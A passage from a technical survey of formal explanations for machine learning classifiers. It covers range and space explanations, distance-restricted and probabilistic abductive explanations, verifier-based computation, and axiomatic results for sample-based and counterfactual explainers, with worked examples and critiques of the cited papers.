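*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses both the step size and the order. Its first method, Onestep, uses an optimisation solver to find each limit directly instead of approaching it in steps. Its second, Twostep, restricts how far some features can expand at first so that others have room to grow. The paper compares the two on 12 datasets, using linear support vector machines and small neural networks. Twostep increased coverage by up to 72.6% on average across datasets and took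 about 56% longer. Unlike the interval counts, this result measures coverage directly, and it suggests that a careless order loses much of the possible coverage.

In later work on tree ensembles, Izza, Ignatiev and others look for the ranges with the greatest possible coverage, which they call a most general explanation. This is a different problem from inflating an AXp well, as the fourth row of the table shows. The largest ranges around (1, 1, 3) restrict x₂, which allows x₃ to fall to 1.4. The AXp leaves x₂ free, so widening x₁ and x₃ would not find these ranges in any order.

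### Space explanations and Craig interpolation

Ranges always form a box, while the boundary between two classes is often slanted. A space explanation can follow it, because it can be any formula that guarantees the class. Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas by Craig interpolation. Suppose two formulas A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula I that meets three conditions:

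- A entails I.
- I and B contradict each other.
- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

For a space explanation, A fixes each input variable at its value in the instance. B describes the network and the feature domains, and requires a different class. A and B share only the input variables, so the interpolant I constrains only those variables. The instance satisfies I because A entails I. Every input that satisfies I gets the same class as the instance, because an input with another class would also satisfy B, and I and B cannot both hold.

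In the small network, A is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3. To get the other class, the second hidden unit has to be above zero, which requires x₂ > x₁ + x₃. Since x₂ is at most 4, B implies x₁ + x₃ < 4. But A implies x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3, and adding these gives x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. This inequality follows from A and contradicts B, so it is an interpolant. A solver similarly proves that A and B are contradictory by adding up multiples of inequalities, then extracts the interpolant from the proof.

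Different extraction algorithms give interpolants of different strength. The strongest one that Labbaf and colleagues tried freed no features, so it was no more general than the original input. The table compares a more typical setting with AXps and ranges on their heart-attack network, which has 50 hidden units. All figures are averages.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Seconds |
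|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| AXp widened into ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The space explanation is the fastest to compute because its one solver call starts with every input feature fixed, so the solver only has to trace a single input through the network. For the same reason, Labbaf and colleagues could explain images of handwritten digits for a network with 200 hidden units in about 10 seconds per image.

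A feature counts as freed in the second column even if its value can change only slightly, so the column doesn't measure volume. Labbaf and colleagues compared the regions directly and found that neither the ranges nor the space explanations contained the other. Their results therefore don't establish that space explanations cover more than ranges, although the small network shows that they can.

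Explanations become harder to read as the model grows. For the digit images, most of the algorithms produced 209 inequalities, and one produced more than 67,000. Coverage alone is also a poor goal for formulas of any shape, because the formula that describes the whole class is a space explanation with the greatest possible coverage, but it is as complicated as the classifier the user wanted explained.

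## Guarantees that hold nearby or with high probability

A guarantee over the whole feature space takes a lot of computation to prove for a neural network, and explanations that meet it often need many features. Researchers have weakened the guarantee in two ways. Distance-restricted explanations only have to hold for inputs close to the instance. Probabilistic explanations can have exceptions anywhere, as long as the exceptions are rare.

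### Staying close to the instance

To define "close", we choose a distance ε and a norm, which is a rule for measuring how far an input x is from the instance v. A set X is a distance-restricted weak AXp if

∀x ∈ F: (x_X = v_X ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε) → κ(x) = κ(v)

and a set Y is a distance-restricted weak CXp if

∃x ∈ F: x_(N∖Y) = v_(N∖Y) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

The AXps and CXps are again the subset-minimal sets. Common choices for the norm are the number of features that change (the Hamming distance), the sum of the changes, and the largest change to any one feature (the max norm). Ordinary explanations are the special case with the Hamming distance and ε equal to the number of features.

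The hitting-set theorem still holds, as *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) points out. X is a weak AXp exactly when N∖X is not a weak CXp, and the rest of the proof does not depend on which inputs are considered. In one new case, no input within ε has a different class, so there are no CXps and the only AXp is the empty set. For example, the bank refuses the loan applicant with four yeses only after at least three answers change. Under the Hamming distance, the applicant's only AXp is therefore ∅ when ε = 2, and the three ordinary AXps return when ε = 3.

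In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) give an example with three real-valued features. The class is 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The instance (1, 1, 1) is in class 1, and its only ordinary AXp is {1, 2, 3}. If we consider only points within distance ε = 1 of the instance, measured by the sum of the changes, the AXp shrinks to {1}. With x₁ fixed at 1, x₂ + x₃ would have to rise from 2 to above 4 to change the class, a total change of more than 2, which exceeds ε. The AXp is ∅ for ε up to 0.5, {1} for ε above 0.5 and up to 2, and {1, 2, 3} for larger ε.

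The max norm gives different answers, because every feature can change by ε at once:

| ε (each row includes its upper limit) | CXps | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | ∅ |
| 1/3 to 0.4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| 0.5 to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| 1 to 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| above 2 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

A set that is sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, so the smallest explanation never gets shorter as ε grows. (*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes explanation size as "inversely related" to ε, which is backwards.) But an individual feature can gain or lose relevance as ε grows. Feature 2 is relevant at ε = 0.45, irrelevant at 0.75 and relevant again at 1.5. An auditor checking whether a sensitive feature matters could therefore get either answer, depending on ε.

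A norm also needs the features to share a common scale. For the bank's original form, someone would have to decide how many years of age count as much as 10,000 in savings. With yes/no features under the max norm, the AXp is ∅ for every ε below 1 and the ordinary AXps return at 1, so no choice of ε gives an intermediate result. Most of the experiments use images, which avoid both problems because all pixels share one scale.

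### Robustness checks as oracle calls

To test whether X is sufficient within ε, the oracle searches for an adversarial example that is within ε of v and has the same values as v on the features in X. Tools for verifying neural networks can already do this search. Under the max norm, fixing a feature means shrinking its permitted range to a single value. Marques-Silva concludes that computing a distance-restricted explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features. Deciding robustness is NP-hard, but there is an annual competition for these tools, and any improvement in them also speeds up the computation of explanations.

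The deletion algorithm works unchanged, but it needs a call for each of an image's hundreds of pixels. VeriX, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, tests the pixels one after another. Its 2024 successor, VeriX+, uses binary search, trying to free a batch of pixels with one call and splitting the batch in half if that fails. Also in 2024, Izza and others sped up the process by searching for several counterexamples in parallel. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban put the limit for provably minimal explanations with VeriX and VeriX+ at 20 to 60 hidden units.

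Izza and Marques-Silva used parallel search to find CXps. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, with ε = 0.15, their method took about 16 minutes per image on 30 processors, while ordinary binary search did not finish within four hours. The CXps contained 572 of the 784 pixels on average. CXps tend to be short for tabular data, but here each pixel's value can change only slightly, so changing the prediction can require changing hundreds of pixels at once.

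### Larger neural networks

On large networks, a verifier often runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample. The deletion algorithm then has to keep the feature it is testing fixed, so the result is still sufficient but may not be minimal. De Palma and colleagues ran this procedure on two convolutional networks with a 60-second limit per call. It took between 45 minutes and 7 hours per image and never found a counterexample, so it didn't show that any of the fixed pixels were needed.

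They therefore sort the features into three groups: those the verifier proves can be freed, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it can't decide. Later searches let the undecided features vary too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In a small example with nine features, the standard procedure fixes features 6, 7 and 9, the last two only because time ran out. The new procedure marks 7 as undecided and finds counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9. Counting 7, it fixes one more feature than the standard procedure, but it leaves only one undecided instead of two.

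The table gives their results on handwritten digits. They used the standard procedure for the two small networks and the new one for the two large networks. An ε of 0.25 means each pixel can change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

| Hidden units | ε | Pixels fixed (of 784) | Undecided pixels among them | Time per image | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not given | 21 seconds | 100 |
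| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not given | 48 seconds | 100 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes | 3 |

This is a large increase from the 64 hidden units that ordinary AXps have reached. However, the last row is based on only three images, and both large networks were specially trained to make them easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even these networks are small compared to many in real use.

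They also call the features with counterexamples "clearly decisive", which is too strong. Each counterexample may depend on changes to undecided pixels, so it proves that a pixel has to stay in the explanation only if all the undecided pixels could be freed together. The verifier failed to determine whether they could.

Boumazouza and colleagues free several features at once instead of testing them one at a time. For each rival class, they compute a linear function that gives an upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score for any input within ε. The problem then resembles explaining a linear model, where each freed feature uses up part of a margin. In their example, the predicted class has a margin of 10 over one rival and 20 over another. Features 1, 2 and 3 use 2, 7 and 3 of the first margin and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. Features 1 and 3 can be freed together because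 they use only 5 of the first margin and 11 of the second. Freeing feature 2 as well would use 12 of the first margin, which exceeds the 10 available.

After freeing a batch, the method limits how many more features can vary, computes tighter linear functions and tries to free another batch. The linear functions overestimate the rival classes' scores, so the resulting explanation is sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. A final run of VeriX+ removes them. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone.

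| Network | ε | Features, VeriX+ alone | Time | Features, combination | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but the third row is an exception.

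They also explained a residual network with five convolutional and two linear layers, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. The images had 1,024 pixels and ε was 2/255. Repeated batch freeing took 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the complete method, which is hard to reconcile with the 476 because the method's last step can only free more pixels. With either number, the explanation fixes more than half the image to guarantee that changes too small to see won't alter the class.

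A distance-restricted AXp holds only within distance ε of the explained input, so unlike an ordinary AXp, it isn't a general rule for other inputs. Two images can agree on every pixel in the explanation and still get different classes if they differ by more than ε elsewhere. A short explanation may also just mean that ε was small. In the extreme case, an empty explanation (∅) shows that the network is robust near this image, but the prediction can still depend on the pixels.

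### Conditions on a network's internal representation

A person learns little from a list of 457 pixels, even when it is correct. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, instead state conditions on what the network computes internally. They study networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are representative image parts from the training data. A prototype's activation measures how closely the best-matching part of the image resembles the prototype. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations.

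Their example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet, the original network of this kind, explains a prediction by listing the prototypes with the highest activations. If it lists only one, the explanation is "royal beak, 8", which implies that no other activation is above 8. An image with the activations 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 also fits this explanation, but scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

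An abductive latent explanation has to rule out such cases. Let f(x) be the internal representation of x, and let φ be a condition that f(v) satisfies. The explanation is correct if

∀x ∈ F: φ(f(x)) → κ(x) = κ(v)

In the penguin example, naming the two highest activations is enough to guarantee the prediction, as long as activations can't be negative. The royal beak has an activation of 8, the neck patch has 3, and all the others must be between 0 and 3. In the worst case, royal still scores higher, 95 to 81. The neck patch counts towards emperor, but the explanation needs it because its activation limits the others to at most 3.

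Soria and colleagues compute these explanations without a solver. One of their methods uses the triangle inequality to bound several activations from one known distance. If part of an image is at distance 1 from the royal-beak prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from the emperor-beak prototype, then the image part is between 4 and 6 away from the emperor-beak prototype.

This guarantee has no ε and covers every image that satisfies the condition. But a user can't check the condition by looking at an image, and it doesn't identify which pixels matter. Training produces only vectors, and people add names like "royal beak", so the guarantee doesn't extend to every picture in which a person sees one.

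### Allowing rare exceptions

A weak probabilistic AXp for a threshold δ is a set X with

Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | x_X = v_X) ≥ δ

Here δ is a probability threshold, whereas earlier it was the tolerance for outputs. A probabilistic AXp is a weak probabilistic AXp with no proper subset that also qualifies. The probability compared with δ is the same as an anchor's precision. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, treat all inputs as equally likely, so this probability is the share of matching inputs that get the same class. Setting δ = 1 gives ordinary AXps.

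Fixing more features can lower this probability. Take the classifier κ(x) = ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ and the instance (1, 1), which has class 1:

| Features fixed | Matching inputs | Share in class 1 | Qualifies for δ = 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | all four | 3/4 | yes |
| {1} | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/2 | no |
| {2} | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 | yes |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1) | 1 | yes |

Fixing x₁ at 1 removes two inputs in class 1 and keeps the only input outside it, (1, 0). So ∅ qualifies but the larger set {1} doesn't, which means monotonicity fails.

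The hitting-set theorem also fails. If a set shares a feature with every set in a collection, so does any set that contains it. Therefore, no collection of contrastive explanations can have ∅ as a hitting set but not {1}.

The deletion algorithm relied on monotonicity to finish in one pass. Without it, one pass can keep a feature that could be removed. Suppose the algorithm starts from {1, 2} and first tries to remove feature 2. It keeps 2 because {1} doesn't qualify, then removes 1 and returns {2}, even though ∅ also qualifies. Repeating the pass until nothing changes fixes this case and always gives a locally minimal set, meaning one from which no single feature can be removed.

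A locally minimal set can still have a smaller qualifying set inside it. Suppose two sensors each read low, normal or high, and a classifier returns 1 if both read normal or neither does. In the case we want to explain, both read normal. The probability that the classifier returns 1 is 1 if we fix both readings, 1/3 if we fix either one, and 5/9 if we fix neither. With a threshold of δ = 0.5, we can't drop either sensor alone, but we can drop both together. To prove that a set of 30 features is fully minimal, we may have to test more than a billion subsets, instead of the 30 we test for local minimality.

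Local minimality seems to be a good substitute for subset-minimality in practice, at least for decision trees. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 99.8% of the explanations computed this way were provably subset-minimal.

### The cost of counting

A probabilistic sufficiency test has to count counterexamples, whereas an ordinary one can stop at the first. In 2021, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether some set of at most k features reaches the probability threshold is NP^PP-complete for classifiers written as Boolean circuits. Even checking a proposed set takes an oracle that determines whether most inputs satisfy a condition. Izza and colleagues expect a practical algorithm for the general problem to need exponentially many calls to a counting oracle.

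Decision trees are much easier, because counting the matching inputs in each leaf is quick. Finding a probabilistic AXp of a tree is still hard, but a limited number of calls to an NP oracle is enough to find one.

For random forests and binarised neural networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, Izza and colleagues look for locally minimal sets of features and estimate the probabilities. One of their algorithms uses an approximate model counter and the other uses random sampling. On the binarised networks, they report explanations one-third to two-thirds shorter than AXps. But these explanations allow exceptions, and the share of exceptions is only an estimate.

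### How the threshold and the distribution decide the answer

Izza and colleagues also give a decision tree with three features and an instance whose only ordinary AXp is {1, 2, 3}. Fixing features 1 and 3 gives a probability of 0.8. Both {1, 2} and {2, 3} give 0.75, {3} gives 0.7, and {1} and {2} give 0.6 or less. The explanations therefore depend heavily on δ:

| δ | Probabilistic AXps |
|---|---|
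| 0.7 | {3}, {1, 2} |
| 0.75 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |
| 0.8 | {1, 3} |
| above 0.8 | {1, 2, 3} |

At δ = 0.7, the result also depends on the order in which the deletion algorithm tries to drop features. If it tries feature 3 first, it returns {1, 2} and misses the shorter explanation {3}. There is no theoretical reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.75, so reporting one of these sets without its threshold is close to meaningless.

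The input distribution can change the explanation even when δ stays the same. In the example with κ(x) = ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, suppose x₁ is 1 for 90% of inputs and x₂ is independently 1 for half of them. The probability for ∅ drops from 0.75 to 0.55, so with δ = 0.7 the explanation changes from ∅ to {2}. The uniform distribution isn't neutral either, since it gives impossible combinations of features the same weight as common ones.

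With a probabilistic explanation, a user cannot conclude that another person with the same values for the features in the explanation will get the same decision. Learning more about the input can also lower the probability of that decision. In the uniform example, the probability of class 1 is 3/4 for someone who knows nothing about the input. If they then learn that x₁ = 1, which is also true of the explained instance, it falls to 1/2. With an ordinary AXp, no further fact about the input can weaken the guarantee.

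## Axioms for explainers, and explanations drawn from samples

Someone choosing an explainer now has many definitions to pick from. Experiments can compare explainers on particular datasets, while the axiomatic method compares them in general. Researchers list properties that a good explainer should have, called axioms, and look for groups of axioms that no explainer can satisfy together. For compatible groups, they try to prove a representation theorem, which states exactly which explainers satisfy the axioms. A similar theorem shows that Shapley values are the only way of dividing credit that satisfies a certain short list of axioms.

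### Ten axioms for explaining a class

*Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) applies the method to explainers that answer the question "Why does the classifier assign class c?" The question is about the whole class, not one applicant. An answer is a set of reasons, and each reason is a set of conditions such as "Credit = yes". We write L(c) for the set of reasons that an explainer L returns for class c, and E ⊆ x if the input x meets every condition in a reason E.

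A condition is relevant to class c if some input in the class meets it and can leave the class when only that feature changes. A condition is core to c if every input in the class meets it. For the loan rule, all four "no" conditions are relevant to a refusal, but only "Credit = no" and "Bank = no" are core. All four "yes" conditions are relevant to an approval, but none is core, because either good credit or savings is enough on its own. In the table, Rel(c) and Core(c) are the sets of relevant and core conditions.

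| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | every class has a reason | L(c) ≠ ∅ |
| Explainability | no reason is empty | ∅ ∉ L(c) |
| Irreducibility | removing any condition l from a reason lets in an input from another class | ∀E ∈ L(c), ∀l ∈ E, ∃x ∈ F: E∖{l} ⊆ x ∧ κ(x) ≠ c |
| Feasibility | every reason matches some input in the class | ∀E ∈ L(c), ∃x ∈ F: E ⊆ x ∧ κ(x) = c |
| Representativity | every input in the class matches some reason | ∀x ∈ F: κ(x) = c → ∃E ∈ L(c): E ⊆ x |
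| Relevance | reasons contain only relevant conditions | ∀E ∈ L(c): E ⊆ Rel(c) |
| Coreness | reasons contain only core conditions | ∀E ∈ L(c): E ⊆ Core(c) |
| Exhaustivity | every relevant condition is in some reason | ∀l ∈ Rel(c), ∃E ∈ L(c): l ∈ E |
| Completeness | every core condition is in some reason | ∀l ∈ Core(c), ∃E ∈ L(c): l ∈ E |
| Coherence | reasons for different classes contradict each other | ∀E ∈ L(c), ∀E′ ∈ L(c′), c ≠ c′: E ∪ E′ is inconsistent |

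A set of conditions is inconsistent if it gives one feature two different values, so Coherence means that no input can match reasons for two classes.

Coreness and Exhaustivity are incompatible. "Credit = yes" is relevant to approvals but not core, so Exhaustivity requires that at least one reason contain it, which Coreness forbids. Coreness also conflicts with the combination of Success and Explainability. Approvals have no core conditions, so Coreness allows only the empty reason for an approval.

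### Sufficient reasons and necessary reasons

Coherence and Coreness lead to different kinds of explainer. Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence exactly when each of its reasons guarantees the class and every input in the class matches at least one reason.

For the main step of the proof, suppose E is a reason for class c, but some input x matches E and has another class c′. By Representativity, x also matches some reason E′ for c′. Then x meets the conditions in both E and E′, so E ∪ E′ is consistent, which contradicts Coherence. Conversely, if sufficient reasons for two different classes were jointly consistent, some input would match both and belong to both classes, which is impossible.

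If we add Irreducibility, the reasons must also be minimal, which makes them prime implicants. For approvals, these are the three terms of the loan formula.

The four axioms determine what kind of reason an explainer returns, but they don't guarantee a full list. Amgoud and Ben-Naim state that only the explainer that returns every minimal sufficient reason satisfies all four, which isn't quite right. For the classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), class 1 has three minimal sufficient reasons: x₁ ∧ x₂, ¬x₁ ∧ x₃, and x₂ ∧ x₃. An explainer that returns every minimal sufficient reason except x₂ ∧ x₃ still satisfies the axioms, because every input in class 1 matches one of the other two.

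A reason is necessary for a class if every input in the class meets all the reason's conditions. Necessary reasons are therefore exactly the sets of core conditions, and the Coreness axiom characterises explainers that return only necessary reasons. A refused applicant can use a necessary reason to see what would get them the loan. "Credit = no" is core to refusals, so anyone with a good credit score gets the loan. But necessary reasons don't let us predict refusals, because someone over 20 who borrows for education gets the loan even with poor credit and no savings. For approvals, an explainer limited to necessary reasons can return only the empty reason or nothing.

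### Explanations that only have to hold on a sample

Checking a sufficient reason against the whole feature space requires an oracle and a logical description of the classifier. A cheaper option is to check it only on a sample D of inputs whose classes we know, such as the training data or the bank's past decisions. For an instance v in the sample, a set X of features is a sample-based weak AXp if

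∀x ∈ D: x_X = v_X → κ(x) = κ(v)

A sample-based AXp is a subset-minimal set with this property. This is the earlier definition with "every input" replaced by "every input in the sample".

The computation works for any classifier, including a neural network far too large for a solver. With m rows and n features, testing a set takes about mn steps, and the deletion algorithm finds an AXp in about mn² steps. For 10,000 rows and 50 features, that is 25 million simple comparisons.

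We can also compute the CXps directly from the sample. For each row with a different class, we take the set of features on which it differs from v. The subset-minimal sets among these sets are the sample-based CXps and, by the hitting-set theorem, their minimal hitting sets are the sample-based AXps. There are fewer CXps than rows, so it is easy to decide whether a feature is relevant on the sample. Finding a smallest AXp is still NP-hard, because suitable rows can encode any hitting-set problem.

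The result depends heavily on which rows are in the sample. Suppose it contains only the loan applicant with four yeses and a refused applicant with four noes. They differ on every feature, so each feature is an AXp by itself, including {Age}, although being over 20 doesn't guarantee a loan. If we replace the refused applicant with two others, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), the differences are {Purpose, Credit, Bank} and {Age, Credit, Bank}. These are the applicant's true CXps, so three of the 16 possible inputs are enough to give exactly the right explanations.

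A sample gives the right explanations of v exactly when it contains a witness for each of v's true CXps. This condition is hard to meet with real data, because if changing one feature would alter the prediction, the sample must contain a row that matches v on every other feature. Without such rows, some sample-based AXps leave out conditions needed to guarantee the classifier's prediction.

Explanations from a sample can also contradict each other. Suppose the sample has two rows, (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 0. The rules "x₁ = 1 gives class 1" and "x₂ = 1 gives class 0" both hold on this sample. But both apply to the unseen input (1, 1), so at least one of them is false for the classifier. If the classifier is κ(x) = x₁, the second rule is false, and it uses a feature that the classifier ignores.

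Amgoud and Ben-Naim present explainers of this kind as an abstraction of Anchors and LIME, and prove that such explainers can violate Coherence, Relevance and Representativity. The abstraction is loose, since Anchors tolerates exceptions and LIME doesn't search for sufficient sets. But more careful searching can't fix the problem the theorem identifies, because a set with no exceptions in the sample can still be wrong about other inputs.

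### Properties that sample-based explainers can't combine

In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) examine which properties an explainer can still have when it works from a sample. They return to explaining single instances, so an explanation of v is a set of v's own values. Several of their axioms share a name with one of the ten above but are defined differently.

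| Axiom | What it requires for an instance v in a sample D |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | explanations contain only values that v has |
| Validity | no row of D matches an explanation of v and has another class |
| Success | v has at least one explanation |
| Coherence | explanations of rows in different classes never match the same input, even outside D |
| Irreducibility | removing any condition lets in a row of D with another class |
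| Strong Irreducibility | removing any condition lets in an input of F with another class |
| Completeness | the explainer returns every set of v's values that is sufficient on D |
| Strong Completeness | the explainer returns every set of v's values that is sufficient on F |
| Monotonicity | adding rows to D never removes an explanation |
| Counter-Monotonicity | adding rows to D never creates an explanation |

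The word "strong" is confusing here, because Irreducibility implies Strong Irreducibility and Completeness implies Strong Completeness.

The most important conflict is between Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility. The two-row sample isn't enough to prove it, because an explainer could use "x₁ = 1" for class 1 and "x₁ = 0" for class 0, which never match the same input. Amgoud and colleagues therefore add the row (0, 0) in a third class. This row matches both "x₁ = 0" and "x₂ = 0", so neither condition picks out a single class any longer. The only minimal explanation left for (1, 0) is "x₁ = 1", and the only one left for (0, 1) is "x₂ = 1". Both match (1, 1), although they explain different classes.

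The conflict also arises with two classes. Suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are in class 1, and (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are in class 0. The row (1, 0, 0) differs from (0, 0, 0) only on x₁, so its only minimal explanation is "x₁ = 1". Likewise, (0, 1, 1) differs from (0, 0, 1) only on x₂, so its only minimal explanation is "x₂ = 1". Both explanations match (1, 1, 0).

Amgoud and colleagues find four other minimal conflicts among groups of axioms that include Feasibility and Validity:

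- Feasibility, Coherence and Completeness conflict because a full list of the explanations that hold on the two-row sample includes the contradictory pair.
- Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness conflict because adding an unnecessary condition to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.
- Feasibility, Validity, Success and Irreducibility conflict with Monotonicity, and also with Counter-Monotonicity. Suppose (0, 0) is in class 0 and (0, 1) is in class 1. The only minimal explanation of (0, 0) is "x₂ = 0". If we add (1, 0) in class 1, the only minimal explanation becomes "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0", so the new row has removed one explanation and created another.

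They also prove representation theorems. An explainer satisfies Feasibility and Validity exactly when it returns only sample-based weak AXps. If it also satisfies Irreducibility, it returns only sample-based AXps, and if it satisfies Completeness instead, it returns all the sample-based weak AXps. Explainers that satisfy Feasibility, Success and Coherence choose at least one weak AXp for every row, and no input matches weak AXps chosen for different classes.

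### Irrefutable and surrogate explanations

According to Amgoud and colleagues, earlier sample-based explainers satisfied either Success or Coherence, but not both. A trivial explainer satisfies both by returning every value of v as its explanation. This tells the user nothing, so Amgoud and colleagues propose two better explainers.

The irrefutable explainer returns each weak AXp of v that doesn't conflict with any weak AXp of a row in another class. In the two-row sample, "x₁ = 1" conflicts with "x₂ = 1", and "x₂ = 0" conflicts with "x₁ = 0", so only the complete row is left as an explanation. If we add (0, 0) in class 1, "x₁ = 0" no longer explains class 0, so "x₂ = 0" becomes an irrefutable explanation of (1, 0).

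We can test whether an explanation E is irrefutable with at most one check per row, without listing all its possible rivals. For each row u in another class, we take all of u's values except those that contradict E, and check whether they are sufficient for u's class on the sample. If this largest compatible set isn't sufficient, no smaller one is either. The test takes about m²n steps, and finding a minimal irrefutable explanation takes up to n tests, or about m²n² steps. This is polynomial, but for 10,000 rows and 50 features it is 250 billion steps, compared with 25 million for a sample-based AXp.

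The surrogate explainer builds a second classifier, such as a decision tree, that is easy to explain and agrees with the original on every row of the sample. It then returns the weak AXps of this surrogate over the whole feature space. Coherence follows because the surrogate gives each input only one class. A suitable tree always exists, since we can keep splitting until every row has the right class, and standard algorithms build one in polynomial time.

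Amgoud and colleagues compare the explainers on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. On this sample, a minimal explanation for why an antelope is a mammal is that it gives milk, and one for why a crow is a bird is that it has feathers. The two conflict because an input can have both features, though no animal in the dataset does. The irrefutable explanation they found for the antelope has 14 conditions, including four legs, a tail and a lack of venom, and none of them can be dropped. The surrogate tree tests for milk first, so its explanation is "gives milk" for the antelope and "gives no milk and has feathers" for the crow.

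The surrogate's short explanation in this example depends on an arbitrary choice of tree. For the two-row sample, a tree that tests x₁ gives the explanation "x₁ = 1" for class 1, while a tree that tests x₂ gives "x₂ = 0". Both trees fit the sample perfectly, but they classify (1, 1) differently. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate's explanations may not be explanations of the original classifier.

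Irrefutable explanations are more cautious but have the same weakness. In the two-row sample with (0, 0) added, "x₂ = 0" is irrefutable, but the original classifier could put the unseen inputs in any class. With a third feature, the input (1, 0, 1) matches "x₂ = 0" but might still get class 0. Amgoud and colleagues also prove that for any coherent choice of explanations, some surrogate agrees with the sample and makes all of them true. Coherent explanations could therefore all be true of one classifier, but it may not be the one the user asked about.

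### Five types of counterfactual

Contrastive explanations have had a similar treatment in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, where Amgoud and Cooper characterise five types of counterfactual using nine axioms. Success, Feasibility and Coreness are close to the axioms above, and Non-Triviality is Explainability under another name. Equivalence requires all instances in the same class to have the same explanations. The other four axioms cover how a change to the instance x alters its class:

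- **Sceptical Validity:** if we change the features in the explanation E and no others, the class changes whatever new values we choose.
- **Novelty:** E contains no value that x already has.
- **Strong Validity:** no input that matches E has x's class.
- **Weak Validity:** putting the values in E into x changes its class.

Two of the five types are necessary reasons, which consist of values the instance has and would need to lose to change class. The other three are sufficient reasons, which consist of values that would produce another class. The table lists only the subset-minimal explanations of each type for the refused loan applicant with yes on Age and no on the other features.

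| Type | Axioms that characterise it | Explanations of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | Credit = no; Bank = no |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | Purpose = no; Credit = no; Bank = no |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | Age = yes and Purpose = yes; Credit = yes; Bank = yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | Credit = yes; Bank = yes |
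| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | Purpose = yes; Credit = yes; Bank = yes |

"Purpose = yes" is only a credulous reason, because it gets this applicant the loan but wouldn't help someone aged 20 or under. Guaranteeing the loan for everyone would also require "Age = yes", but Novelty rules out values the applicant already has. A conjunctive counterfactual combines values to change with values to keep, so it is a global sufficient reason.

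With yes/no features, sceptical necessary reasons and credulous sufficient reasons identify the same features. They can differ when features have more values. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier suggests the beach on hot days. It suggests the mountains on mild days for a friend who likes climbing and on freezing days for one who likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. "Hot" is a credulous sufficient reason against the cinema, because the classifier suggests the beach on any hot day. There is no sceptical necessary reason, because the classifier still suggests the cinema if the temperature changes to mild, the activity changes to climbing, or both change, to mild and skiing.

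This example illustrates the paper's proof that no explainer can satisfy Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity together. The paper also proves that none can satisfy Success, Novelty and Strong Validity together. Of the five types, only global and credulous sufficient reasons exist for every prediction. Almost all existing counterfactual tools return credulous sufficient reasons and differ only in how they rank them, for example by the number of features changed or the distance from the instance.

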